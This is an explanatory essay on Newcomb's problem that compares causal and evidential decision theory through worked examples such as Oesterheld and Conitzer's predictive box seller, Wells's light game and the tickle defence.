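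Wells describes a game in which an observer looks at the players' eyes and fills the opaque box for those whose eyes seem to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and makes about $1 million a month. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and makes about $1,000. Blue is rich but chooses badly, since he gives up $1,000 every month for nothing. Wells then supposes that the Predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. If so, one-boxers are rich because of that property, much as Blue is rich because of his eyes.

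Wealth sometimes does show who chooses well. In another of Wells's games, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 a round on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups face the same odds, so those who pay can't blame the coin for their losing more. Wells's test is whether the people being compared had an equal opportunity to succeed. They did in the coin game, but not in the eye-colour game or Newcomb's problem.

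The eye-colour game is an imperfect analogy for Newcomb's problem because Blue already knows the colour of his own eyes. He learns nothing new about the box from his choice, so he should take both boxes under either EDT or CDT. The chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the scan found, and their choice is the best evidence they have. Wells notes this difference in a footnote. An evidential theorist can therefore accept that the eye-colour game shows how rich people end up doesn't always reflect how well they decided, but deny that this is true of Newcomb's problem.

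Yudkowsky objects for a different reason. He thinks the Predictor is fair because it leaves the million for anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. It would be unfair if it rewarded a particular gene or a particular style of reasoning, but a person can choose to take one box, unlike a gene. He compares Rachel to someone who jumps off a cliff and complains that the people who stayed at the top had an unfair advantage. He thinks it is a mistake to call yourself more rational than someone if their choice is the only thing you envy.

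This is a good answer to the claim that the Predictor rewards irrationality as such, but a weaker answer to Joyce, because the Predictor pays people according to what it forecasts they will do. If it expects someone to take both boxes and they take only one, they get nothing. That would have happened to Rachel if she had refused the money, so she can envy Irene for being richer without thinking that refusing would have made her as rich.

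### Ahmed on who faces the same choice

Arif Ahmed, the best-known living defender of EDT, accepts that a two-boxer gets more than they would have got by one-boxing, given what is in the box. But in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he says that this "looks beside the point". Schwarz explains Ahmed's charge in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that borrows Lewis's title. According to Ahmed, causal theorists simply have an intuition that it matters how things would be if one acted otherwise, and they keep it even though people who consider such things do consistently worse than people who ignore them.

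Anyone who counts poverty against the two-boxer still has to say why it doesn't always count against others. Gallow's dialogue illustrates the difficulty with a game in which both boxes are transparent, an example that goes back to Gibbard and Harper. Erica, the one-boxer, saw that one box was empty and took both. Another player, Fred, saw a million dollars in that box and took only that one, leaving $1,000 in the other. Erica thinks Fred was foolish, but he is richer than she is. If Erica's winnings in Newcomb's problem show that she is more rational than Chloe, the two-boxer, then Fred's winnings in the transparent game should show that he is more rational than Erica.

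Erica gives Ahmed's answer: people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred could see a million and Erica could see that there wasn't one, so their results aren't comparable. In the ordinary game, neither Erica nor Chloe could see into the opaque box, so they had the same evidence and Erica thinks the comparison between them is fair. On this view, the opportunities that matter depend on what the chooser knows, not on what the box contains. Elga points to a later paper in which Ahmed defines this kind of opportunity, which he calls an "E-opportunity". It would block the reply that two-boxers and people like Causey never had anything better available.

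Weatherson doubts that Erica and Chloe satisfy Ahmed's conditions. A committed two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty, and a committed one-boxer thinks it is full, so they assign different probabilities before either of them chooses. A one-boxer might reply that the two agree on the conditional probabilities, but a causal theorist will ask why those should decide what is fair.

Schwarz would sort the players by facts outside their control, here whether the million is in the box. Within each group, the two-boxers do better. Comparing people across the groups is like noticing that first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers and advising everyone to fly first class. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify this sorting without assuming what is in dispute. Schwarz agrees, but says the same is true of sorting players by their evidence. Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) similarly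 concludes that the argument ends in deadlock.

Ahmed has also tried to use two-boxers' other commitments against them. In a *Frankfurt case*, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person acts of their own accord while a bystander waits, ready to make them act that way if they show signs of choosing otherwise. Frankfurt's followers usually say that this person had no opportunity to do anything else. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts this can no longer use the defence from opportunities. Two-boxers who reject that description can ignore the argument.

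By the end of Gallow's dialogue, Chloe has stopped trying to equalise opportunities. She proposes judging choosers by how much wealth they create, whatever they started with, much as one judges an heir's investments by what they added to the inheritance. Over a long run of games, a two-boxer is offered an average of $101,000 per game and takes all of it, while a one-boxer is offered an average of $901,000 and leaves $1,000 behind every time. Erica objects that she was offered so many millions because she left the thousands behind. Chloe replies that the Predictor could have made all its forecasts before the first round, in which case nothing Erica did could have added a single million. They part without agreeing.

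### A seller who predicts her customers

The replies so far assume that the two-boxer was given worse options. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore looked for a case in which a follower of CDT could keep all their money but gives some of it away. They grant that no theory can make its followers the richest in every case, since one can always imagine a game that pays people for following a rival theory. But anyone free to walk away from such a game wouldn't lose money because of it.

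In their case, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer to leave. Both of them believe that her forecast is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other randomising device and cares only about the expected amount of money. After subtracting the price, the results are:

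| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower of CDT can't influence yesterday's forecast, so they work with their present credences in the three columns. Call these p1, p2 and p0. B1 contains money unless the seller expected the buyer to take B1, so the credence that it does is p2 + p0. For B2 it is p1 + p0. Since the three credences add up to 1:

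(p2 + p0) + (p1 + p0) = 1 + p0 ≥ 1

Two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be below one half. At least one box must therefore seem at least 50 percent likely to contain the $3, and buying that box has an expected value of at least:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

A buyer who is sure the seller predicted one of the two purchases, and thinks both predictions equally likely, will value each box at exactly this much. Buying nothing is worth $0, so CDT recommends buying a box whatever the buyer's credences are.

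The seller sees the matter differently. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is only a 0.25 chance that it holds $3, and the buyer's expected result is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

In a hundred purchases at these odds, about 75 buyers lose a dollar and 25 gain two, for a total loss of $25. The causal calculation gives an expected total gain of at least $50. After buying B1, a buyer thinks it 75 percent likely that the seller predicted this, and so would value B2 at $1.25 or more. An ideal agent can work this out beforehand and know that it will regret whichever box it buys.

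The reply from opportunities has much less force here. Rachel could say that there was no million for her to win, but at least one of the seller's boxes always has $3 in it, and a buyer could have avoided a loss by keeping the dollar. Even Schwarz's way of sorting people doesn't help the causal theorist. Suppose that a large group of causal buyers splits evenly between the boxes, and that whenever the seller is wrong about a buyer, she expected them to take the other box. Among the people for whom she filled only B2, three quarters buy the empty B1, and the average loss is 25 cents per person. Somebody who declined to buy in the same circumstances would lose nothing. A causal theorist can still say that the person who declined passed up a box with $3 in it, but causal buyers in this group pick the wrong box three times in four, so they can't expect to profit from that opportunity.

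Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. A buyer who follows CDT knows that they will buy one on Tuesday, and on Monday they treat that purchase like any other future event, with an expected loss of $0.25. They therefore pay the $0.20, although they could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Even an agent who followed EDT on Monday would pay if they expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss stems from Tuesday's decision.

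### What causal theorists can answer

The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, which weakens an objection a causal theorist might raise, that nobody could predict an ideal agent well enough. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. One box will still look worth at least 5 cents more than its price, and the buyer will lose about 5 cents on average. Most people are predictable to some degree. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 percent more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, anyone with a copy of its code could predict its choices perfectly.

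Letting the buyer toss a coin helps in the original game, because a purchase the seller can't foresee earns 50 cents on average. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than taking the box that looks best, so an agent who breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory just as well. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer reach for a coin. Randomising then loses money even on the causal calculation, so the buyer goes back to picking a box.

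Other defenders may say that the buyer has deliberated badly. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), made this reply to examples by the philosopher Andy Egan in which agents foresee that they will regret whatever they do. Joyce held that CDT asks agents to commit to a choice only after they have considered all their information about what their acts would cause. A buyer who leans towards B1 learns from this that B2 is more likely to be full. They should then lean towards B2, which makes B1 look better, and so on until neither box seems preferable. This is sensible advice, but each box then still looks worth 50 cents more than it costs, so the buyer still buys one.

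Gallow's Erica uses a similar game to explain what goes wrong. The Predictor, who is right 80 percent of the time, puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he does not expect the player to choose. Chloe wavers until the doors seem equally good, picks one, and calculates an average return of $50. But the Predictor has scanned her brain and can also foresee how she will break the tie, so she actually averages $20. Chloe's final theory, on which a good choice wastes as little as possible, lets her take either door, since each wastes $60 on average. This theory can still leave her poorer when there is a safe alternative. In a third game, one envelope holds a certain $20, and the other holds $100 only if the Predictor, now 90 percent reliable, expected her to take the $20. Her theory tells her to take the second envelope, which yields $10 on average. She accepts this and says that the world can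 make rational people poor.

Someone who can't accept that may try to change CDT. One proposal is that agents should choose only *ratifiable* options, which still look best by the causal calculation once the agent is sure of choosing them. The seller's game has no such option. A buyer who is sure of taking one box would prefer the other, and a buyer who is sure of taking neither will think that both are probably full and so would prefer to buy one. Another proposal is that agents should evaluate whole plans in advance, which rules out paying 20 cents on Monday but makes no difference when there is only one decision.

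Oesterheld and Conitzer think it is more promising to drop the assumption that the buyer has one exact credence for each box. The buyer might consider several probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If each box has a 0.25 chance of holding money on its worst distribution, each purchase is worth −$0.25, and the buyer keeps the dollar. But the buyer then turns down both boxes while certain that at least one holds money, which some philosophers consider irrational in itself.

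This version of CDT still recommends two-boxing, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 on every distribution. In the seller's game, buying a box doesn't dominate keeping the dollar, since either box may be empty. The game is therefore a stronger and more direct objection to the standard causal formula, which Oesterheld and Conitzer think it refutes, than to the dominance reasoning that leads people to take both boxes. The seller can't exploit a causal theorist who adopts the cautious rule, but that theorist will still leave Newcomb's game with $1,000.

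## Where an agent who reasons from evidence goes wrong

An ideal agent that follows EDT treats its own act as evidence about something the act can't change. In Newcomb's problem, this leads it to take one box, and it can expect to get the million. In other situations, the same reasoning leads it to give up harmless pleasures and to pay to avoid information.

### A common cause behind the act and the outcome

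Nozick gave an early example in 1969, which Schmidtz and Wright retell with a man called Joe. Joe knows that his father was either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to an inclination toward academic work, and Tom did not. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete. But he reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and therefore less likely to get the disease, so he gives up the career he wants. Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can affect who his father was.

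In a *common-cause case* like Joe's, one earlier factor produces both the act and the outcome, so the two go together although neither affects the other. The best-known version comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, but suppose that Fisher had been right and that smoking was a harmless pleasure. Some invented figures for a thousand people show what would follow:

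| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 400, of whom 120 get cancer | 100, of whom 30 get cancer |
| Without the gene | 100, of whom 5 get cancer | 400, of whom 20 get cancer |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 125 get cancer | 500, of whom 50 get cancer |

Carriers of the gene have a 30 percent risk and everybody else has a 5 percent risk, whether or not they smoke. Yet 25 percent of smokers get cancer, compared with 10 percent of non-smokers, because most smokers are carriers. Say that smoking is worth 5 units of utility and cancer costs 100. For an agent who knows only these figures, the evidential values are:

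V(smoke) = 5 − 0.25 × 100 = −20

V(don't smoke) = 0 − 0.10 × 100 = −10

EDT recommends not smoking. For the causal calculation, let g be the agent's credence that they carry the gene. Their risk of cancer is 0.05 + 0.25g whatever they do:

U(smoke) = 5 − 100(0.05 + 0.25g) = −25g

U(don't smoke) = −100(0.05 + 0.25g) = −5 − 25g

Smoking scores 5 units higher than abstaining for every value of g. If all 500 smokers quit, the same 175 people would still get cancer. An agent who abstains because smoking is evidence of cancer loses the pleasure of smoking and gains only a more optimistic estimate of their chances of avoiding the disease.

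Readers may resist this conclusion because they know that real cigarettes kill. Schmidtz and Wright stress that the evidential advice is wrong only because smoking is known to be harmless in the story, and that someone unsure of the causes should not smoke. A follower of CDT can agree, and on the figures above would quit if they expected smoking itself to add more than five percentage points to their risk.

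*Egan and Agents* quotes an example by Huw Price that avoids the distraction. Doctors discover that the early stage of a migraine, before the headache, makes people eat chocolate, and that chocolate doesn't cause migraines. The paper argues that an intelligent person with no training in decision theory would clearly see that a sufferer who likes chocolate should eat it.

These cases matter because they resemble Newcomb's problem, where an earlier state of the chooser's brain leads both to the choice and, through the Predictor's scan, to the contents of the box. Anyone who takes one box but would eat the chocolate has to find a relevant difference between the cases. Many people hold both views. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that most people who have argued about medical cases there reject the evidential advice, including Yudkowsky, who takes one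 box. The post itself defends the evidential advice.

Schwarz reports that Ahmed, in his book, responds by rejecting most of the supposedly realistic examples and accepting only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two similar people separately decide whether to cooperate. EDT recommends cooperating and CDT doesn't, and Schwarz finds neither answer obviously wrong. Nozick himself saw a weakness in his example, since wanting an academic career should be as strong a sign of the inherited tendency as choosing one. If so, Joe already has the bad news before he chooses, and he gains nothing by choosing athletics. Evidential theorists have developed this into a general reply, the "tickle defence".

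### The evidential altruist

In the second scene of Elga's play, Ms Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, whose laboratory always acts to minimise the expected number of shocks people receive. Evidentia takes out a stun gun and prepares to shock her, admitting that the shock will do no one any good. But a device on the ceiling scanned both their brains last week, after Evidentia noted the visit in her calendar. If it predicted that Evidentia would shock her visitor, it left Neutra alone. If it predicted that Evidentia would refrain, it made sure that Neutra received twenty equally painful shocks that week.

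| | Device expected a shock | Device expected no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shock Neutra today | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
| Don't shock her | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

If the device is right 95 percent of the time, the expected totals on the evidential calculation are:

Shock: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21 = 2

Don't shock: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 20 = 19

Evidentia concludes that kindness requires her to fire. Neutra points out that she herself remembers what happened last week, while Evidentia doesn't know. They want the same thing, and Neutra would still prefer not to be shocked if she also had all of Evidentia's evidence. So a better-informed person with the same goal advises against firing, much as the friend who helped fill the boxes would advise taking both. Evidentia accepts every step of this argument but still begins to pull the trigger.

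Neutra then offers to tell Evidentia how many shocks the device delivered. Evidentia refuses to listen, for Neutra's sake. If she learned that Neutra had received no shocks, she would see her choice as between a total of 0 and 1, and if she learned that there had been twenty, as between 20 and 21. Either way she would put the gun down, but then the device would probably have foreseen this and delivered the twenty shocks.

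An administrator announces that the device scanned Neutra by mistake, and that Neutra must now decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that it would be rational and kind for Neutra to fire. But Evidentia knows what happened to her own body last week, and from her point of view another shock can only add to the total. She therefore begs Neutra not to fire, hoping that Neutra will be irrational or unkind.

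Causey and Evidentia point out that their situations differ only in the props, so anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should also approve of the stun gun. Neutra calls them both bonkers. Elga thinks that at least one of Neutra's reactions must be mistaken, and that defenders of either theory need an *error theory*, an explanation of why the mistaken reaction is so tempting. An evidential theorist might say that readers see the scene through Neutra's eyes and forget how little Evidentia knows. This reply has some force against the complaint about the shock, but less against the complaint about Evidentia's fingers in her ears, since she could have learned the truth just by listening.

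### Paying not to know

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that gathering evidence before a decision is always rational if it costs next to nothing. For example, someone who looks out of the window before deciding whether to take an umbrella can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't. Evidentia, who reasons from evidence, violates this principle, and Wells shows how much such an agent would pay to avoid evidence in Newcomb's problem.

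In his version, the agent can either look inside the opaque box before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidential agent who looks will take both boxes whatever they see, because by then the choice only affects whether they get the extra $1,000. With a 90 percent Predictor, looking is therefore worth $101,000. An evidential agent who pays the fee will take one box, which is worth $900,000 before the fee. They would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing inside a box whose contents are already fixed. A causal agent looks and takes both boxes.

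Avoiding information isn't always a mistake. Schwarz calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" and discusses counterexamples. Evidential agents who pay a moderate fee also remain richer on average than causal agents who look, so Wells doesn't use this game to argue that EDT makes people poor. Still, the evidential agent pays to protect itself from its own theory, because before looking it hopes to take one box and knows that it won't if it sees the contents. The causal buyer who paid 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale had a similar problem.

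In his 1981 paper on CDT, Lewis wrote that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. Gallow makes a similar complaint in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, saying that EDT favours acts that bring good news about the world even when they make the world worse. Joe, the abstaining smoker and Evidentia all choose acts of this kind.

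An evidential theorist can reply that agents should judge an act by considering only the possibilities in which they perform it and asking how likely each good or bad circumstance is among those. On this view, it would be strange to ignore the evidence an act provides. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but concede that this reply makes it hard to show from Newcomb's problem alone that managing the news is a mistake, because the right answer to that problem is disputed. A critic needs a case in which managing the news is plainly foolish or loses money.

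### Equal opportunities and an evidential loss

Wells tried to supply a case in which it loses money, by adding a Predictor to his coin game, in which the box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice and the player can take it for free or pay $3,000. After the coin has settled the contents, the Predictor forecasts whether the player will pay and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the Predictor expects the player to take it for free, the light is on.
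- If the box holds the invoice and the Predictor expects the player to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the Predictor tosses a coin to decide.

The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

Suppose the Predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the player pays for the box, the forecast must have been "pay", and the light could then be on only if the box held the cheque. If the player takes the box for free, there is a one in three chance that it holds the invoice. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off, and the average results are:

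| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying looks better by $333 in both columns, so Eva, who follows EDT, will pay whether she sees the light on or off. But people who pay see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box for free see it on three quarters of the time. Averaged over both columns, paying loses $2,000 and taking the box for free gains $1,000. Before she looks, Eva therefore hopes not to pay, but she knows that she will if she looks. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and expects to lose $1,000 overall. Wells shows that her choices are the same if the Predictor is only 99 percent reliable.

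Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever colour it is. Paying $3,000 would leave her $3,000 poorer whether the box holds the cheque or the invoice. She gains $1,000 a round on average. A fair coin determined the box's contents before the Predictor did anything, so Eva can't complain that Casey was offered better boxes. Wells taunts evidential theorists by asking why they are poor when the setup is fair.

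Frank Arntzenius had made an earlier attempt. He described a bettor who must choose between the Yankees, who win 90 percent of their games, and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor first tells the bettor whether their bet will win. Whichever answer they hear, an evidential agent bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if it wins and loses less if it loses. The agent therefore loses 70 cents a game on average. Wells agrees with critics that the example fails, because among people who have heard the same answer, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. The loss appears only if one evaluates their choice from the position of someone who has heard nothing. Eva, by contrast, already expects the loss when she pays her fee, before she sees the light.

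Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself in advance to look at the light and then take the box for free. Some philosophers hold that cases like this show only that the ability to bind oneself is useful. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why only Eva loses.

### Ahmed's reply

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which evidential agents do worse than causal agents with the same opportunities. Ahmed derives four problems from the coin game. Evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each, though he grants that the evidential agents typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents and do worse.

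The central complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is that Eva and Casey don't face the same choice when they decide whether to look at the light. Eva expects to follow EDT afterwards and Casey expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen next. A CDT agent who expected to switch to EDT before the second stage would also pay the fee. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed on this point, even though they want to refute EDT.

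Wells's argument still fails if we compare only people who have already seen whether the light is on. When it is on, those who pay for the box average $3,000 and those who don't average $2,667, so people who make the evidential choice end up richer on average. A causal theorist will reply that everyone in the first group had a cheque waiting, whereas a third of the second group had an invoice. Opportunities are equal only before anyone looks, and at that point Eva and Casey disagree about what they will go on to do.

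Weatherson still thinks the case works, because one-boxers and two-boxers also differ in their expectations, so Ahmed's standard would rule out comparing them too. This is a good reply to anyone who argues against CDT on the grounds that two-boxers end up poorer. It gives less support to Wells's stronger conclusion that EDT is false, since one can also respond by giving up both that argument and Wells's.

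### The prisoner who pays for bad news

In Isaacs and Levinstein's own case, which has no Predictor, captors toss a fair coin and will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before they do either, he goes through two rounds with a signal light. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and green otherwise. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is sure that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

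If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he does, he learns that he is someone who pays, so he may have rigged this red light himself, which would make it weaker evidence. His exact credence in that case depends on how people should reason when they don't know what time it is, which philosophers dispute. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid most of that dispute with a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice.

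Suppose he sees a dim red light. If the dim light comes first, it is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. If it comes second and John pays whenever he sees red, those probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.19, because a red light in the first round guarantees another. The averages over the two rounds are 0.945 and 0.145, so his credence in torture is:

0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867

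Paying lowers John's estimate of his chance of being tortured from 0.9 to 0.867. He would give far more than a dollar or two for a real reduction of that size, so EDT recommends paying. But the captors torture half of the prisoners who pay and half of those who don't. Prisoners who pay see more red lights, so each light is a slightly weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning before each attack and pays to get some false alarms too, so that each warning will be less depressing.

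This is a purer example of managing the news than the earlier ones. Eva's fee at least prevents a later choice that she expects to regret, whereas John has no later choice that could help him. The argument that two-boxers are foreseeably poorer also counts against EDT here, since payers are tortured just as often and have less money. John wants to avoid torture, and paying to see extra red lights doesn't help him do that, even though an evidential theorist could count moments instead of people and say that torture follows a smaller share of the red lights that payers see.

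The case has some weak points. It depends on memory loss, though Isaacs and Levinstein say that a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike would work as well. They accept that EDT would probably give different advice if it allowed only ratifiable options, but they think this restriction sometimes rules out every option. Ahmed would apply the ostrich label only to theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend that, but John has still paid for nothing.

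### Whether the two theories are level

Judged by how much money their followers end up with, CDT and EDT are now roughly level. Causal agents lose money they could have kept to the seller of boxes, as evidential agents do to John's captors. Schwarz notes that CDT also has trouble with sequences of choices, and Wells's game, if it is fair, is a further problem for EDT. Greene (2018) concludes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the wealth of evidential agents in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

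Weatherson doubts that the test can rank the theories at all, and supports this with a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint about Wells. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon who can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has almost certainly foreseen what the player would announce after each result. If the announcement tells the demon nothing about the coin, or comes as a surprise, the demon guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

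| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player announces "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player announces "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player announces "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player announces "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces "up" after heads. After tails, an evidential agent announces "down", because the demon will have predicted this and will guess correctly, giving a payoff of 44. If the agent announced "up" instead, the demon would guess at random and the average payoff would be 34. The evidential agent therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Some versions of CDT also recommend "down" after tails, but the version that Gallow defends recommends "up". The demon then learns nothing from the announcements, so all four payoffs for "up" are equally likely and the average is 127.

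Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 400, which a player can win only after heads, when the two theories agree about what to do. If x replaces the 400, Gallow's agent averages (108 + x)/4 and the evidential agent still averages 42. The evidential agent then averages slightly more than Gallow's agent if x is 59 and slightly less if x is 61, although neither agent's choices have changed.

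## What complete self-knowledge does to the choice

Until now, the ideal agent has needed to know only the rules of the game and the Predictor's record. If it also knows its own beliefs, desires and decision theory, it can work out what it will choose before it chooses. This knowledge can make the evidential calculation impossible, or reverse which choice of boxes has the higher expected value. In some other problems, it stops the agent from settling on any choice.

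### When an act has probability zero

EDT weights outcomes by conditional credences, and a conditional credence is a ratio. Let c be the agent's credence that it will take one box. With a 90 percent Predictor, its credence that it will take one box and find the million is 0.9c, so:

Cr(million | one box) = 0.9c / c

This ratio equals 0.9 whether c is one half or one in a billion. But if c is exactly zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that is certain of taking both boxes therefore can't calculate V(one box), and so can't show that two-boxing is better. Likewise, an agent that is certain of taking one box can't calculate V(two boxes).

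An ideal agent knows that it always follows its theory, so once it finishes the calculation, it is certain which act it will perform. The conditional credence it just used for the rejected act is then undefined. The causal calculation still works, because it uses the agent's unconditional credence that the million is there.

One repair is to treat conditional credence as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that Frank Ramsey, who first developed a systematic theory of credence, favoured this approach. He thought a person could have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, also allows gaps in an agent's credences, provided that one could fill them in consistently. EDT then works again, but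 in a slightly different form from Jeffrey's, which gave every act a probability.

### Predicting an act while deciding on it

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think the mistake is to let an agent assign probabilities to the acts it is deciding between. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction." The agent may still have credences about its later choices and about other people's choices.

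*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) illustrates the appeal of this view with a friend who says he will gamble away a windfall. He agrees that spending it on repairs would be better, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he is speculating about something that is his to decide.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers an agent that prefers taking both boxes and can buy a bet that pays $100 if it does. Because the agent controls whether it wins, it should be willing to pay any price up to $100 and then take both boxes to collect. If the price an agent will pay measures its credence, this agent is certain that it will take both. But then it has ruled out one-boxing, and Levi thinks that an act the agent has ruled out isn't an option. That leaves only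 the act its decision theory recommends, so the theory has no alternative to forbid. To avoid this result, Levi denies that a deliberating agent has credences about what it will choose.

Rabinowicz replies that betting on an act is different from deciding to perform it. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate alone. Similarly, an agent willing to bet on two-boxing *and* take both boxes may refuse the bet if it isn't sure that it will then take both boxes. Levi answers that the agent controls the whole combination, so this doubt cannot arise. Rabinowicz thinks the argument shows only that bets are a poor measure of credences about one's own acts, because offering an agent a bet on an act gives it a new motive to perform that act. This seems the better conclusion, since a belief can exist even if one way of measuring it would change it.

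Joyce goes further in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), holding that agents need beliefs about their own acts. Such beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. If an agent's growing confidence that it will take both boxes helps cause it to do so, that confidence is evidence for itself, and the agent may disregard any evidence from its past. Joyce agrees with Levi that nobody should reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it." Liu and Price therefore consider the dispute largely verbal, since Joyce counts as a kind of belief what Ramsey would have called an intention.

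Banning credences about acts does have a cost, because other credences can imply them. If p is the agent's credence that the million is there, then:

p = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), so c = (p − 0.1) / 0.8

An agent that is 30 percent confident of the million must be 25 percent confident that it will take one box. If it may not have a credence about its own choice, it may not have one about the million either. A two-boxer needs neither credence, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the probability of the million. Few decision problems have an option that is better whatever the probabilities.

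Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. He reads the Predictor's reliability as the probability of a choice given the forecast. To derive the probability of a forecast given the choice from this, the agent needs probabilities for the forecasts, and these imply probabilities for its own acts. Neal avoids the difficulty by stipulating the Predictor's accuracy for each choice directly.

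### The tickle defence

As Nozick saw, Joe can already infer the bad news from his wish for an academic career. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this observation into the tickle defence of EDT. A "tickle" is anything an agent can notice in itself that provides the evidence its act would otherwise have provided.

Suppose that, in the invented smoking example above, everyone with the gene has a craving and nobody else does. Someone who feels the craving has a 30 percent risk of cancer whether they smoke or not, so the evidential value is −25 for smoking and −30 for abstaining. Someone without the craving has a 5 percent risk either way, so the values are 0 for smoking and −5 for abstaining. EDT now recommends smoking to both, as CDT does.

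Not every common cause produces a craving, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has something as good. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the argument, which applies to the boxes in four steps:

1. Some earlier state of the agent explains both its choice and the Predictor's forecast.
2. In a rational agent, that state can affect the choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make one act look best.
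3. The agent knows this, and knows what its beliefs and desires are.
4. Once it takes them into account, its choice tells it nothing more about the earlier state, and so nothing more about the opaque box.

In an example with a thousand players, half lean towards one box when the Predictor examines them and half lean towards both. The Predictor detects each player's leaning perfectly and fills the boxes accordingly, but one player in ten then acts against it.

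| | Leaned towards one box (million present) | Leaned towards both (opaque box empty) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 450 | 50 | 500, of whom 450 find the million |
| Take both boxes | 50 | 450 | 500, of whom 50 find the million |

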